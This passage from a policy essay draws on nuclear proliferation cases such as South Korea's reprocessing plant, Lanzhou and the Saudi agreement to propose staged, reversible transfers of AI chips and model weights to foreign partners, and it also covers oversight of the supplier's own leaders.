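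A supplier should slow down when a partner asks for something its stated purpose does not require. American officials noticed that South Korea had no economic need for a reprocessing plant. The AI equivalent might be a ministry that requests a model's weights when it could do its work by using the model over a network. A supplier also has reason to delay the next stage and reassess the transfer if the partner holds military exercises with a rival or comes under a new ruler with a different base of support.

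A supplier that stops a transfer partway may leave a plant that the partner can finish alone, as the Soviet Union did at Lanzhou in 1960. Another supplier may also finish it, as Russia did at Bushehr. The supplier should therefore divide the transfer into stages, so that it could accept the outcome if it stopped after any stage and the partner completed the rest without it. For example, if the United States stopped after supplying chips for a tenth of a five-gigawatt data centre's power, the partner could use the remaining capacity for Huawei chips.

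The other mistake is a public breach that makes backing down humiliating. The sequence below is meant to avoid both mistakes. It is an untested starting point, because it draws heavily on the South Korean case, a single success with an unusually dependent partner.

1. Establish the facts and the legal rights before making any demand. Washington spent about five months on this in 1975, and Seoul accepted its veto over American-supplied fuel. The danger is delay, since five months is longer than some model weights keep their lead.
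2. Bring in the other suppliers. French and Canadian help left South Korea with nowhere else to go. This will fail if the other supplier is a rival, and China has no reason to help the United States restrain a Gulf state.
3. Quietly hold back whatever the partner would find hardest to make. Khrushchev did the reverse in 1959, when he refused the bomb design but kept equipping the enrichment plant. For AI, the supplier should hold back new chips and unreleased models first, and keep sending security fixes that protect outsiders too. The partner may notice and start stockpiling.
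4. Make a specific demand in private, with a penalty and an offer. For Seoul the penalty was the reactor loan, and the offer included support for talks on a shared regional plant. The partner may think the supplier is bluffing, so the supplier must be willing to carry out the threat.
5. Offer a pause that the partner's leader can accept without embarrassment. American officials kept a moratorium in reserve as a "face-saving way" for Park to back down. A pause can hide continued work. It can also look like a refusal, as Khrushchev's proposed two-year delay did to China, if nothing valuable comes with it.
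6. Shut off what the supplier still controls, including user accounts, encryption keys and export licences, and bring its staff home. This fails if the partner has already copied the weights or can run the site alone.
7. Announce the break only when private pressure has failed. Canada's suspension of cooperation after 1974 did little to India's existing capability. A public break mainly warns other suppliers, and it may harden the partner, as even a private Soviet refusal hardened China.

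Model weights are an exception to this order. If the supplier believes that its partner is about to seize a data centre or copy a model, it should erase the keys at once and explain afterwards. The supplier can withdraw chips slowly and politely because the partner cannot duplicate them.

### When the supplier's own leaders are the problem

Conditions on a transfer work only if the supplier is willing to enforce them. Khrushchev promised China a bomb in 1957, within months of needing Mao's support against his rivals, and nobody in Moscow could stop him.

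American presidents face more obstacles, but they can get past most of them. The president can exempt a nuclear agreement from any of the nine criteria, approve an export that does not meet the regulator's criteria, and waive the cut-off after a breach. Congress must vote to approve an exempted agreement. To block an ordinary agreement, such as the Saudi one, Congress has to pass a resolution that can survive a veto, which takes two-thirds of both chambers.

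The Saudi agreement shows how far a government can move from its earlier position. As a senator, Marco Rubio co-wrote a bill that would have required Saudi Arabia to accept the Additional Protocol and give up enrichment. As secretary of state, he signed the memorandum to the president on an agreement that requires neither. The administration expects commercial gains and wants Saudi recognition of Israel, which may be worthwhile but would not make a secret enrichment plant easier to find.

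AI transfers face fewer checks than nuclear ones. The State Department must write an assessment of the proliferation risk before a nuclear agreement goes to Congress. No similar requirement appears to exist for a large sale of chips to a partner, and BIS can change its licensing policy without asking for public comment, as it did for China in January 2026. A written assessment, completed before anyone promised the chips, would record what the partner could keep after a break, though it would not stop a determined president.

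Reviewers sometimes prevail, as they did over South Korea's planned reprocessing plant. In July 1975 Secretary of State Henry Kissinger held up the plan to confront South Korea about the plant, and his officials suspected that he did not want to press an already uncertain ally. They rewrote the memorandum to argue that the plant would endanger the alliance, and he approved the plan later that summer. It helped that no American leader had promised the plant to President Park Chung-hee.
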